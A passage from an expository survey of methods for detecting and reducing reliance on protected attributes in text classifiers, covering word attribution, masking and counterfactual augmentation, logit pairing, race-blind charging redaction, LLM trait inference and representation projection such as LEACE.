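| Attribution method | BERT: fall in score after masking top words (points) | BERT: correlation with swap gap | Qwen3-4B: correlation with swap gap |
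|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 13.2 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Plain gradient, size | 4.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, size | 4.8 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, average | 10.7 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 6.0 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Several methods gave useful warnings for BERT. On Qwen3-4B even the best correlation, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in swap gaps, and KernelSHAP was almost useless. The results also depend on how the auditor combines the numbers for each word. Integrated Gradients scored 0.25 on Qwen3-4B with one method of combining them and 0.04 with the other.

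Greco and colleagues preferred Integrated Gradients partly because removing its top words did more damage to the classifier. In the table's second column, masking attention's top words did much less damage than masking those from averaged Integrated Gradients, yet attention tracked the swap gaps better. A method can be good at finding the words that matter most overall without being good at finding unequal treatment of groups. However, the comparison uses the swap gap as the ground truth, so a method gets no credit for detecting a word that influences the score equally for every group.

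Detection was almost as good with an incomplete word list, when the researchers measured attributions only for "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her" but calculated swap gaps with 222 words per gender. Pronouns are unusually common, so an incomplete list may not work as well for religion or disability.

The researchers also ran a small study of whether explanations help people detect bias, with six annotators and 48 predictions. The annotators rated how much a prediction relied on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the swap gap when they saw the absolute size of occlusion scores, and 0.25 with KernelSHAP. They found a gradient-based method the easiest to interpret, but the correlation with that method was only 0.12, so an explanation that people find clear may do little to help them find bias.

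Attributions worked poorly for choosing the fairest of several classifiers, although Greco and colleagues suggest comparing classifiers by their reliance on protected words. Ranking classifiers by average attribution on protected words was less reliable than ranking them by the swap gap measured on a separate sample of 200 to 500 comments. For the general-purpose language models, ranking by the sample's swap gaps gave exactly the right order. Neither method predicted which classifier would have the smallest differences in error rates between groups.

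Using attributions as a penalty during training had mixed effects. With Integrated Gradients on BERT, the swap gap for race fell from 3.6 to 3.0 points, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.4%. When the researchers chose the strength of the penalty to equalise missed toxic comments between groups, the difference in missed comments fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points. But when they chose it to equalise false alarms, the difference in false alarms rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points.

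## Removing or masking the words and retraining

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on protected words can change the training texts, hide the words from the classifier, or add a penalty to the training objective. Most of these methods start from a list of protected words, and many of their failures come from words that aren't on the list.

### Deleting or replacing words in the training texts

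Greco and colleagues compared five ways of changing the training texts. The first deletes every text that contains a protected word. If too many of the comments containing "gay" are labeled toxic, a classifier can learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity, and deleting all the comments that contain it removes the pattern. This method removed only about 6,000 of 159,571 Wikipedia comments. It would leave very little to train on in a set of biographies, where almost every text contains "he" or "she".

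The second method deletes only the protected words and keeps the rest of each text with its label, so the classifier has to predict the label from the other words. It suits small datasets better, but it also deletes words such as "black" where they don't refer to people. A developer could delete these words only where they refer to people. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) describes a model that takes a text and a definition of the word and predicts whether "Asian", for example, refers to a person or a cuisine.

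The other three use replacements. One replaces each protected word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a word embedding, which places words used in similar contexts close together. Another adds a new sentence for each of the five neighbours, which enlarged the training set by 108,000 examples. The last replaces each protected word with a broader term, as "animal" is broader than "dog".

Greco and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier on each altered dataset, then ranked each classifier's 400 most influential words and had GPT-3.5 label them as before.

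| Change to the training texts | Protected words in top 400 | Of these, also in the original top 400 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 93 | 93 | 0.815 |
| Texts deleted | 37 | 16 | 0.816 |
| Words deleted | 40 | 21 | 0.828 |
| Broader term | 51 | 32 | 0.812 |
| One synonym | 56 | 36 | 0.812 |
| Several synonyms | 80 | 50 | 0.783 |

Deleting the words removed more than half of the measured reliance. F1 did not fall, partly because the retrained classifiers flagged fewer harmless comments. The small differences in the table deserve little weight. Greco and colleagues trained every classifier except the original, which was publicly released, so a one-point change in F1 could come from the training run.

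They suggest that replacement does worse because it can bring new protected words into the texts. The counts support this for replacement with several synonyms, which produced 30 new protected words in the top 400. But replacing with one synonym produced 20 and using a broader term produced 19, about the same as deleting texts (21) or words (19). The main difference is that more of the old words remained after replacement. The nearest neighbours of "gay" probably include "lesbian" and "homosexual", so this method often replaces one protected word with another already on the list.

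Sixteen of the original words still influenced the score after the developer deleted every training comment containing them, probably because of what BERT had learned about them earlier. If BERT represents a deleted word much like one that remains in toxic comments, the deleted word can also raise the score.

For the company reviews, Greco and colleagues chose the words from the reviews but deleted them from the Wikipedia training data. The number of protected words among the top 400 fell from 76 to 16 when they deleted texts and to 19 when they deleted words. That may be close to the practical minimum, since 400 words drawn at random from their 15,000 candidates would include about 14 of the 540 protected words in their dictionary. F1 rose by about one point, but they measured it on Wikipedia comments because the reviews had no labels. The result therefore shows that the new classifier relies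 less on protected words in the reviews, but not how accurate it is on the reviews.

### New protected words in place of the old

Deletion worked less well for sentiment. Greco and colleagues trained a classifier on about 160,000 tweets and Reddit comments about India's 2019 election, and 16 of its 200 most negative words were protected. After they deleted those words and retrained, the top 200 still included 16 protected words, two from the original list and 14 new ones. The positive list still had 11, two old and nine new. Deleting whole texts reduced the totals to 8 negative and 5 positive words. F1 was 0.96 in every case.

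Some turnover is automatic because a top 200 always contains 200 words, so when 14 drop out, 14 others move up. If 8% of the words just below the cut-off were protected, as in the list itself, about one of the 14 newcomers would be protected. Ranking alone explains little of the sentiment result, but it could explain most of the toxicity result. There, word deletion removed 72 protected words from a list that was 23% protected, so the same calculation predicts 17 new protected words, and there were 19.

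A more likely explanation for sentiment is that words that occur together can substitute for each other. Suppose "imam" and "mosque" always appear in the same tweets, and a linear classifier needs a total weight of 2 from them to predict the label. Any division of that weight fits the data equally well. If "imam" has 1.5 and "mosque" has 0.5, only "imam" may rank high enough for the developer to notice. After the developer deletes "imam", "mosque" needs the full weight of 2. Deleting the tweets removes both words along with the label, which may be why it produced fewer new protected words.

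The procedure may also have created some of the new associations. Greco and colleagues deleted the protected words on the negative list only from negative texts, and those on the positive list only from positive texts. A word deleted only from negative texts still appears in neutral and positive ones, so its presence becomes evidence that a text isn't negative. The word could then move from the negative list to the positive one. Deleting it from every class would avoid this.

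Even a rare word can determine a classifier's predictions. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes an experiment that linked actors' names to the sentiment of film reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier got every review wrong in which the name pointed to the wrong label. Names in just 0.1% of the reviews, which would be 160 texts in a training set of 160,000, already had a significant effect.

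Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses mathematically what happens when a developer neutralises some misleading features but not others. In one version of the model, each feature pushes the decision one way or the other, and the classifier adds up the pushes. Neutralising some features in this version leaves the weights of the others unchanged.

An incomplete list of words to neutralise can harm a group whose words aren't on it. Suppose a classifier flags comments whose total score is negative. In "My gay friend sings in church", "church" contributes 1, "gay" contributes −1.5 and the rest of the sentence contributes 1, so the total is 0.5 and the comment is classed as harmless. If the developer neutralises only religious words, the total falls to −0.5 and the classifier flags the comment.

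Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst-off combination of features never falls as the developer neutralises more misleading features, although accuracy on other combinations can. The developer's list of misleading features doesn't have to be complete, as long as the genuine evidence outweighs all the remaining ones together. Alavi assumes that these features are independent of each other once the label is known, so the theory doesn't cover cases where the classifier starts relying on words that often appear with the removed ones. Alavi tested the theory on simulated data and images, and its fit to text is uncertain.

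### Masking, swapped copies and logit pairing

In 2018, Garg and colleagues compared masking with two methods that leave the identity terms visible. They trained small neural networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. The methods used a list of 35 terms, and the researchers held out 15 others to test whether any benefit extended to terms not on the list.

Another method adds copies of the training texts with the group words swapped. For a toxic comment containing "gay", the developer adds a copy with "straight" and the same toxic label. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for reducing bias in language models, distinguishes a two-sided version, which keeps the original, from a one-sided version, which discards it. If a developer swaps every text between two groups and discards the originals, the bias changes direction because "straight" takes on the associations of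 "gay". Keeping the originals alongside the copies balances the two words.

With a longer list, adding one random copy per comment doesn't equalize the toxicity rates. Suppose each of 35 terms appears in 100 comments, and 60 of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 10 for each other term. After the developer adds one copy of each comment with a randomly chosen different term, 35% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with about 11% for each other term. The difference falls from 50 percentage points to 24, but the classifier can still learn it.

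Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the difference directly. Let $J$ be the ordinary training loss, $g(x)$ the logit for comment $x$, and $x'$ a randomly swapped version of it. Training then minimises

$$\sum_x J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,|g(x) - g(x')|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy classifier, swapping "gay" for "straight" changes the logit by 3, so each such pair adds $3\lambda$, however insulting the rest of the comment is. The penalty is zero whenever the two words have equal weights, and the ordinary loss determines how large those weights are.

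The table gives averages over ten training runs. The first two columns show how much a non-toxic comment's score changes after a swap. The last two show how much groups differ in the share of non-toxic comments the classifier lets through (true negatives) and the share of toxic comments it catches (true positives).

| Method | Swap gap, listed terms | Swap gap, unlisted terms | True-negative gap | True-positive gap |
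|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Masking removes the gap for listed terms by construction. It also brought the groups' false alarm rates closer together but moved their rates of missed abuse further apart. Strong logit pairing had nearly the same effect. Some comments are toxic only because of the group they name, and a classifier that ignores the group will miss more of them. Only weak logit pairing improved all four figures. Training on swapped copies had little effect, and it increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226 on non-toxic sentences built from templates.

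Overall accuracy hardly changed. Garg and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, and it stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But the Wikipedia test comments mention identity groups less often than the forum comments used to measure fairness, so the AUC could easily stay nearly the same even if the classifier's treatment of comments that mention these groups changed.

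Treating sentences equally can mean flagging more harmless ones. The original classifier gave "Some people are gay" 0.98, "Some people are Muslim" 0.46, "Some people are Jewish" 0.28 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. After masking, all four scored 0.61. With a cut-off of 0.5, the original classifier flags only the sentence about gay people, while the masked one flags all four. Strong logit pairing gave them 0.13 or 0.14, so it treated them alike without flagging any.

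These sentences are unusually short, so the neutral token has a large effect on the score. On the forum comments that contained listed terms, masking made the classifier better at recognising harmless comments and worse at catching toxic ones.

### Words missing from the list

"Christian" was not on the list, so masking left it visible, and "Some people are Christian" scored only 0.16. Masking widened the gap between the Jewish and Christian sentences from 0.24 to 0.45. An incomplete list can therefore create a new inequality between groups whose names are masked and groups the developer forgot to list. For swaps of unlisted terms, masking reduced the average gap only from 0.091 to 0.090. Strong logit pairing reduced it somewhat more, to 0.076.

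Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested what happens when a list of identity terms omits the most relevant words. They trained BERT to detect misogyny in English tweets, using an existing method that penalises high attributions for 24 identity terms. They measured how well it separated hateful from harmless template sentences about women, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Ordinary BERT scored 71.0, and BERT with the penalty scored 78.1. When they removed "woman" and "women" from the list, the score fell to 68.6, which is lower than with no penalty. F1 for hateful tweets in the ordinary test set was 70.2 for ordinary BERT, 60.5 with the full list and 43.7 with the shortened one.

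Their own method, entropy-based attention regularisation, needs no list. A language model such as BERT builds its representation of each word by giving attention weights to the words in the text. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$, the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

measures how widely word $i$ spreads its attention. It is 0 when all the weight goes to one word and about 2.08 when eight words share it equally. The method averages the entropy over the words in each layer of the model, adds up the layers, and subtracts the total, times a constant, from the training loss. Training then favours representations that draw on more of the sentence, which should make it harder for "girl" to determine the result alone.

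The method scored 80.1 on the English template sentences, and its F1 on ordinary tweets was 70.8, about the same as BERT's. On a second English dataset, it raised the template score from 69.4 to 74.3. On Italian it reached only 48.6, no better than chance, though ordinary BERT did no better. Greco and colleagues point out that developers can't choose which protected categories the method affects. The method also doesn't prevent a classifier from using protected words, so it can reduce reliance on them but can't establish that the classifier meets a word-level standard.

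Unlisted words remain a problem for commercial tools. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that moderation services relied too heavily on familiar identity terms. They flagged harmless texts that contained those terms and missed some hate speech that named its target with a new term they didn't recognise.

### Newer versions of these methods

Later researchers have used language models to write more natural swapped texts. Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, changed whole phrases, so that "My Muslim friend went to mosque" became "My Hindu friend went to temple". A second language model checked for swaps that changed the meaning. It could reject changing "cool LGBTQ+ bar" to "cool straight bar" in a request, because the new request might sound exclusionary. After a manual review, the researchers removed 43 of about 16,000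 prompts.

They then trained a small model that takes the scores of three existing safety classifiers as input, giving more weight in training to groups on which an earlier version had performed badly. This helps a developer who can't retrain the existing classifiers. The average variance of the score across swapped versions fell by 66% for hate and 62% for violence. Variance squares the differences, so a 66% drop means typical differences shrank by about 42%. Performance on the original test set fell by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence.

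Rewriting examples more naturally can narrow the gap less than plain pronoun swaps do. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) compared the two methods for a classifier that was 7.2 percentage points less accurate on female than on male examples. Plain swaps reduced the gap to 0.7 points but lowered accuracy on male examples by at least two points. Rewriting gave the best overall accuracy but left a gap of 1.9 points, this time in favour of female examples. Accuracy on female examples reached 100%, which suggests that the test was small or easy.

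Making the wording neutral may also leave the cause of a gap in place. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict anxiety from the clinical notes of children and adolescents. The classifiers missed anxiety in girls more often than in boys, by 9 percentage points on average. The researchers replaced names with labels such as "person1", and "he" or "she" with "they", then retrained the classifiers. The average gap grew by 0.8 percentage points. It narrowed in two of the five age groups and widened in three.

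Deleting the least informative fifth of the sentences instead reduced the average gap by 27%. Boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average, and boys and girls often attended different kinds of clinic, so the notes differed in much more than names and pronouns. Accuracy was only about 61%, so the study is weak evidence about more accurate classifiers.

*COFT* (2026) adapts masking to language models without retraining them. The model processes both the original and the masked prompt, and COFT blends the two sets of logits before choosing each word, accepting only words that are probable under both prompts. If two prompts differ only in a listed group name, their masked versions are identical. Blending equally therefore halves the difference between the two prompts' logits, but removing it completely would require ignoring the original prompts.

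Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) also adapted logit pairing to language models in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They penalised differences in the probabilities that Qwen3-4B gave to each next word under two prompts that differed only in race or gender. This worked well on tests with fixed answers, such as yes or no, which most resemble classification. It worked much less well on free text, where the answers to the two prompts began alike and then diverged. Ordinary training for helpfulness increased the model's bias, and the four methods they tested slowed this increase but did not prevent it.

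The kind of error to correct may also have changed since 2018. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent language models on 421 sentence templates, each completed with the names of seven groups. Differences between groups in false alarms, the problem that prompted much of the early work, largely disappeared when the rest of the sentence was the same. But changing only the group name reversed the verdict for 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. The least consistent model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Masking would remove these reversals if the list of masked words included "women".

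## Testing and removing what the remaining text still reveals

A text can still reveal the protected attribute after a developer deletes every listed word. The developer can check by training a second model to guess the attribute from the remaining text. If the guesses are better than chance, the attribute is recoverable. The developer can then delete more words or try to remove the attribute from the classifier's internal representation.

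### How the test works and what it proves

The tester needs texts for which the attribute is known. After deleting the listed words, the tester trains a model on some of the texts to predict the attribute and counts its correct predictions on the rest.

The accuracy expected from chance depends on group sizes. If 80% of the texts are about men, a model that always guesses "man" is right 80% of the time without using the text. Testers avoid this problem by using equal numbers from each group or by reporting AUC, which measures how well the model's scores rank one group above the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the group sizes. Small tests are also noisy. On 100 texts, random guessing between two equal groups can easily score from 40% to 60%.

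The label a classifier is meant to predict can itself reveal the protected attribute. Most nurses are women, so a model could guess gender fairly well from scrubbed biographies by recognising the nurses. Removing that clue would make it impossible to sort the biographies by occupation. Testers have to compare men and women within the same occupation to find out what else the text reveals.

A successful prediction proves that the information is there, but not that the classifier uses it. A failed prediction proves even less, because a different model or more training data might succeed. Elazar and Goldberg ran into this in 2018 when they tried to remove authors' demographic attributes by adversarial training. They trained a classifier together with an adversary, a second network that tried to predict the attribute from the classifier's internal representation. The adversary learned to predict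 as well as it could, while the encoder, the part that produces the representation, learned to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adversary}},$$

where each $L$ is a network's prediction error and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the encoder gives to making the adversary fail. By the end, the adversary was guessing at chance level. But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new network on its output, the new network predicted the attribute well above chance. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular opponent.

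### Biographies without names and pronouns

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of scrubbed text in *Bias in Bios*. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the first sentence of each, which stated the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They then repeated the training on scrubbed biographies, which also omitted the person's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms".

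The classifiers used three representations of the biographies. The first was a bag of words, which records only which words appear. The second was the average of a biography's word embeddings. The third came from a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order.

They measured bias by comparing women's and men's true positive rates, meaning the share of women or men in an occupation whom the classifier places there. Before scrubbing, the bag-of-words classifier correctly classified 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set and 11.6% of those it correctly classified. If an employer ran the selection again on that second group with the same two rates, women's share would fall to about 9%.

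Women tended to do worse than men in occupations with few women, and better in occupations with many. Scrubbing reduced these gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, but some gaps remained very large and the pattern persisted.

| Representation | Correlation between gender gap and share of women, original text | Same correlation, scrubbed text | Gender guessed correctly from scrubbed text |
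|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 65.5% |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | – |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 68.2% |

The correlations reflect the pattern of the gaps, not their size, so they would have been the same if scrubbing had halved every gap.

For the last column, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained models to predict gender from 42,000 scrubbed biographies, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations. Random guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time, and recognising the occupation would not help. A model that is right about two times in three can't reliably identify any one person's gender, but the same signal can still affect thousands of decisions.

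A real gap between the shares of male and female surgeons that a classifier recognises from scrubbed biographies also shows that the text still differs by gender. If the biographies did not differ systematically, any classifier would recognise the same share of each group. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women describe themselves differently and specialise in different parts of an occupation. Specialisation may be relevant to the job, so an employer should not necessarily want to hide every remaining difference.

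To find the proxies, the researchers looked at which words received the most attention from the network that predicted gender. The same five words appeared repeatedly: "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation network trained on scrubbed biographies gave more attention to "women" in every occupation than the one trained on the original text, apparently using the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns. The effect was smaller for "husband" and "wife".

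A longer list of gendered terms would include all five words, so part of what the test recovered is due to the list being short. But De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word's frequency against its correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

Deleting words only from the training texts, as Greco and colleagues did, can make a classifier more sensitive to those words in use. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network on scrubbed biographies, then tested it on the original ones. Its training texts did not contain "she", yet it gave the word much more attention than a network trained on the originals did. The embeddings already placed "she" near words such as "women", from which the network had learned. Developers can avoid this by also deleting the words from the texts they classify.

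### Police reports without race

American prosecutors have tried a similar approach for human readers. In race-blind charging, software removes racial cues from a police report before a prosecutor reads it and provisionally decides whether to charge the suspect. The prosecutor then reviews the full file and has to explain any change to that decision.

The software was first used in San Francisco in 2019, according to *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025). *Blind Justice: Algorithmically Masking Race in Charging Decisions* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes the pilot, in which the program replaced mentions of race, hair and eye colour, personal names, streets and neighbourhoods with neutral labels. The program had to change "Black male" but leave "black jacket" alone.

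They then used about 400 cases to test how well models and a human reader could tell whether a case involved a Black suspect. A model given the full report and every other detail except race itself had an AUC of 0.92, while a model given the redacted report had 0.75. A member of the research team who read the redacted reports scored 0.65 when rating them one at a time and 0.70 when choosing between two. A model given only the alleged offence scored 0.63, which is a sensible lower limit because a prosecutor has to know the allegation.

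The redaction came close to that floor if judged only by the human reader. The trained model shows that some cues remained, but some of them may have come from outside the narrative, because the model and the reader were also given the suspect's age and sex and whether the police had flagged the case as gang-related. An experienced prosecutor might notice more than the team member did.

The pilot found no clear effect on charging. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with a blind review as without one (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4), a range that includes substantial effects in either direction. There was also little to correct, since charging decisions in the six years before the pilot showed no significant racial difference after similar adjustments. Prosecutors favoured charging in 68% of cases after reading only the redacted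 report, but charged in 57% after seeing everything. Removing personal details may have made prosecutors less sympathetic, or they may have expected the full file to contain more evidence against the suspect than it did.

California has required a blind first review since January 2025. The statute, as published by the legal website Counsel Stack, covers reports from which "direct means of identifying the race" of suspects, victims and witnesses have been removed. This is close to fairness through unawareness, with "direct" in place of "explicitly". In practice, prosecutors must hide explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, people's names and descriptions of skin colour.

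In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested both the state's rule and their own redaction program, bc2. Californian offices used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The program uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to remove what the state requires, as well as hairstyles, hair and eye colour, addresses, neighbourhoods and the names of businesses.

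The researchers first tested bc2's redaction on 1,067 narratives from police departments across the United States. After redaction, 3.3% of narratives still contained at least one item that the state requires prosecutors to hide, compared with 98.2% before. The researchers used a stronger language model to find the missed items and a sample of human labels to correct its errors. General-purpose privacy tools did much worse, even on names alone. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of narratives, and Microsoft's Presidio did so in 71.3%. An earlier version of bc2 had left some targeted information in 30% of narratives, partly because it overlooked police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The current version does so in 6.7%, though this figure may be slightly too low because the researchers found and fixed the errors on the same narratives.

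The researchers then tested whether perfect redaction would hide race. They used the language model Grok 4.3 to search 1,445 narratives, each with a single arrested person of known race, for many kinds of clues, including names, clothing, vehicles, religion and ways of speaking. The model scored each kind from 0 to 100 for how strongly it suggested that the person was not white, and a simple statistical model predicted race from these scores. To imitate each kind of redaction, the researchers left out the scores for whatever it would hide. They compared cases only within the same county, because prosecutors always know which county they work in.

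| Information available | AUC for race within a county | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| After the redaction California requires | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| After bc2's fuller redaction | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| County, alleged offence and structure of the narrative | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

The redaction that California requires removes about 41% of the advantage that the full narrative gives over the basic facts in the last row. Bc2 removes about two-thirds. It eliminates 43% of the advantage that remains under the state's rule, mostly by hiding locations and more physical details. Walia and colleagues recommend that California add both to its list of required redactions.

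These figures are for perfect redaction, and no model was tested on predicting race from text that bc2 had actually redacted. A name in the narrative may also have influenced Grok's score for, say, clothing, which would make redaction look less effective than it is.

The study also shows that a model's failure to predict race is weak evidence that the text doesn't reveal it. As a check, the researchers trained another model on embeddings of the full, unredacted narratives, and its AUC was only 0.673. A tester with only that model would have concluded that an unredacted police report reveals less about race than the clue scores could recover after the redaction California requires. Walia and colleagues attribute the low AUC to having too few narratives to train this kind of model.

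Some cues have to stay because they may be evidence. For example, rewriting a victim's words in African American English would change the record. Photographs and video are hard to redact, so prosecutors either leave them until the second review or exclude the case from blind review. Walia and colleagues also point out that a prosecutor in a county where most arrested people belong to a disadvantaged group may assume that every anonymous suspect does, and so treat them all equally badly.

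It is still unknown whether blind review changes charging decisions. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko registered a randomised trial with five sites and about 49,000 planned cases. Its main outcome is whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. They calculated that the trial would have about an 81% chance of detecting an effect if the initial difference was 2.75 percentage points and blind review removed 90% of it. The trial could easily miss a smaller effect. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but gave no results.

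### Language models that guess without training

The tests described so far require collecting labelled texts and training a model on them. Large language models can often guess personal traits without this preparation, because they have already learned how people in different places and groups write.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, relationship status and place of birth. The models' first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, and one of their first three was correct up to 95% of the time. In one example, a user complained of getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

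The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal information, so the 85% is not the share of all Reddit users whose traits a model could guess. The correct answers were the researchers' own judgements from reading the comments, sometimes with the help of a search engine. The models therefore came close to what careful readers could work out, at about a hundredth of the cost.

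Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through commercial anonymisation tools, which look for items such as names and places. The models could still infer many attributes, including location and age, from slang and context that the tools left in. The study used models from 2023, and later ones are far more capable, so a developer today should expect current models to infer more.

Job applications present the same problem. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites a study by Tan and others in which a model recovered ethnicity from anonymised résumés with an F1 score of 0.97, mostly from the languages that applicants listed. An employer can delete the languages as easily as a name, so this result mainly shows the risk of removing too few details. It doesn't show how much the applicants' prose reveals.

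A language model that helps write a résumé may add clues to the applicant's gender or ethnicity. To test this, Leininger and Veit (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, used profiles without name, age, gender or ethnicity from a German job-matching service. They had several language models write résumés from the same profile under different names, then anonymised the résumés and checked whether gender and ethnicity were still recoverable. Because only the name differed, any remaining signal would have to come from what the model associates with the name, not from the applicant's career.

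A small model trained on a few thousand scrubbed texts may fail to guess a protected attribute that a large language model can guess, so a test that uses only the small model can miss what the texts still reveal. If the classifier is built on a large language model, the guesser should be at least as capable.

### Projecting the attribute out of the representation

Deleting more words eventually makes the text unusable, so some researchers edit the classifier's internal representation of the text instead. They look for the directions in that representation that reveal the attribute and remove them.

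Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and others introduced in 2020, does this in rounds. The developer first trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation $h$. Such a classifier multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a vector $w$. The developer then removes whatever part of $h$ lies along $w$:

$$h' = \left(I - \frac{w w^{T}}{w^{T} w}\right) h.$$

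Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $h$ unchanged. After this step $w^{T}h' = 0$ for every text, so the first classifier can no longer separate the texts by attribute. A new linear classifier may still predict the attribute from another direction. The developer trains one on $h'$, removes its direction as well, and repeats the process until a new classifier does no better than chance. Finally, the developer trains the classifier for the actual task on the resulting vectors.

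One round of projection may not be enough. In an invented example, a representation consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers, each 2 units higher on average for women than for men. Within each group, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 2. The best linear classifier gives the first number four times the weight of the second and, with equal numbers of men and women, guesses sex correctly 87% of the time. After one projection, a new classifier is still right about 65% of the time. A second projection reduces this to 50% but leaves nothing of the representation. Real representations have hundreds of numbers, so a few rounds do less damage, but each round can remove information that the task needs.

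LEACE, published in 2023, gets there in one calculation. It makes the groups' average representations equal, which leaves linear classifiers nothing to find. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two groups' averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. For two groups, and when $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the method replaces $h$ with

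$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction measures how far $h$ lies towards one group. Its average differs by 1 between the groups, so subtracting the fraction times $\delta$ from each $h$ makes the groups' average representations equal. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the representations.

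In the example with two numbers, LEACE keeps the difference between them. Both numbers are 2 units higher for women, so their difference has the same average for both groups and reveals nothing about gender. The task classifier can still use this difference, whereas iterative projection left it no numbers to use.

Both methods remove only traces that a linear model can find. A developer who tests the result with another linear classifier will therefore find no traces, though a more flexible model might. This matters if the developer then puts a multilayer neural network on top of the edited representation, because that network can also use nonlinear patterns.

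### Using self-descriptions in place of labels

Both projection methods also need training texts labelled with the gender or ethnicity of the people behind them, and many organisations don't collect that information. Shao and colleagues' method, H-SAL, is meant for this situation. Instead of labels, it uses what people have written about themselves, such as the "About me" text on a Stack Exchange profile.

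A language model first turns each answer on the site into a list of numbers $h_i$ and its author's self-description into another list $s_i$. Shao and colleagues then calculate how the two vary together across $n$ examples:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i s_i^{T}.$$

A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the directions in the answers that vary most closely with something in the self-descriptions. If the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ of these directions, the edited representation is

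$$\hat{h} = (I - U_k U_k^{T})\,h.$$

One edit covers every trait that people tend to mention about themselves, so the developer doesn't have to choose an attribute first.

Shao and colleagues tested this by using three language models to predict whether answers on four Stack Exchange sites were helpful. They measured how much the share of correct predictions differed between groups of writers. For two groups, the measure is the difference in percentage points, averaged over helpful and unhelpful answers with more weight on the larger gap. For countries, it uses twice the standard deviation across five groups. The table compares the gaps with no removal, removal based on labels (an earlier method called SAL), and removal based on self-descriptions.

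| Attribute and site | No removal | Using labels | Using self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender, Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Gender, English | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
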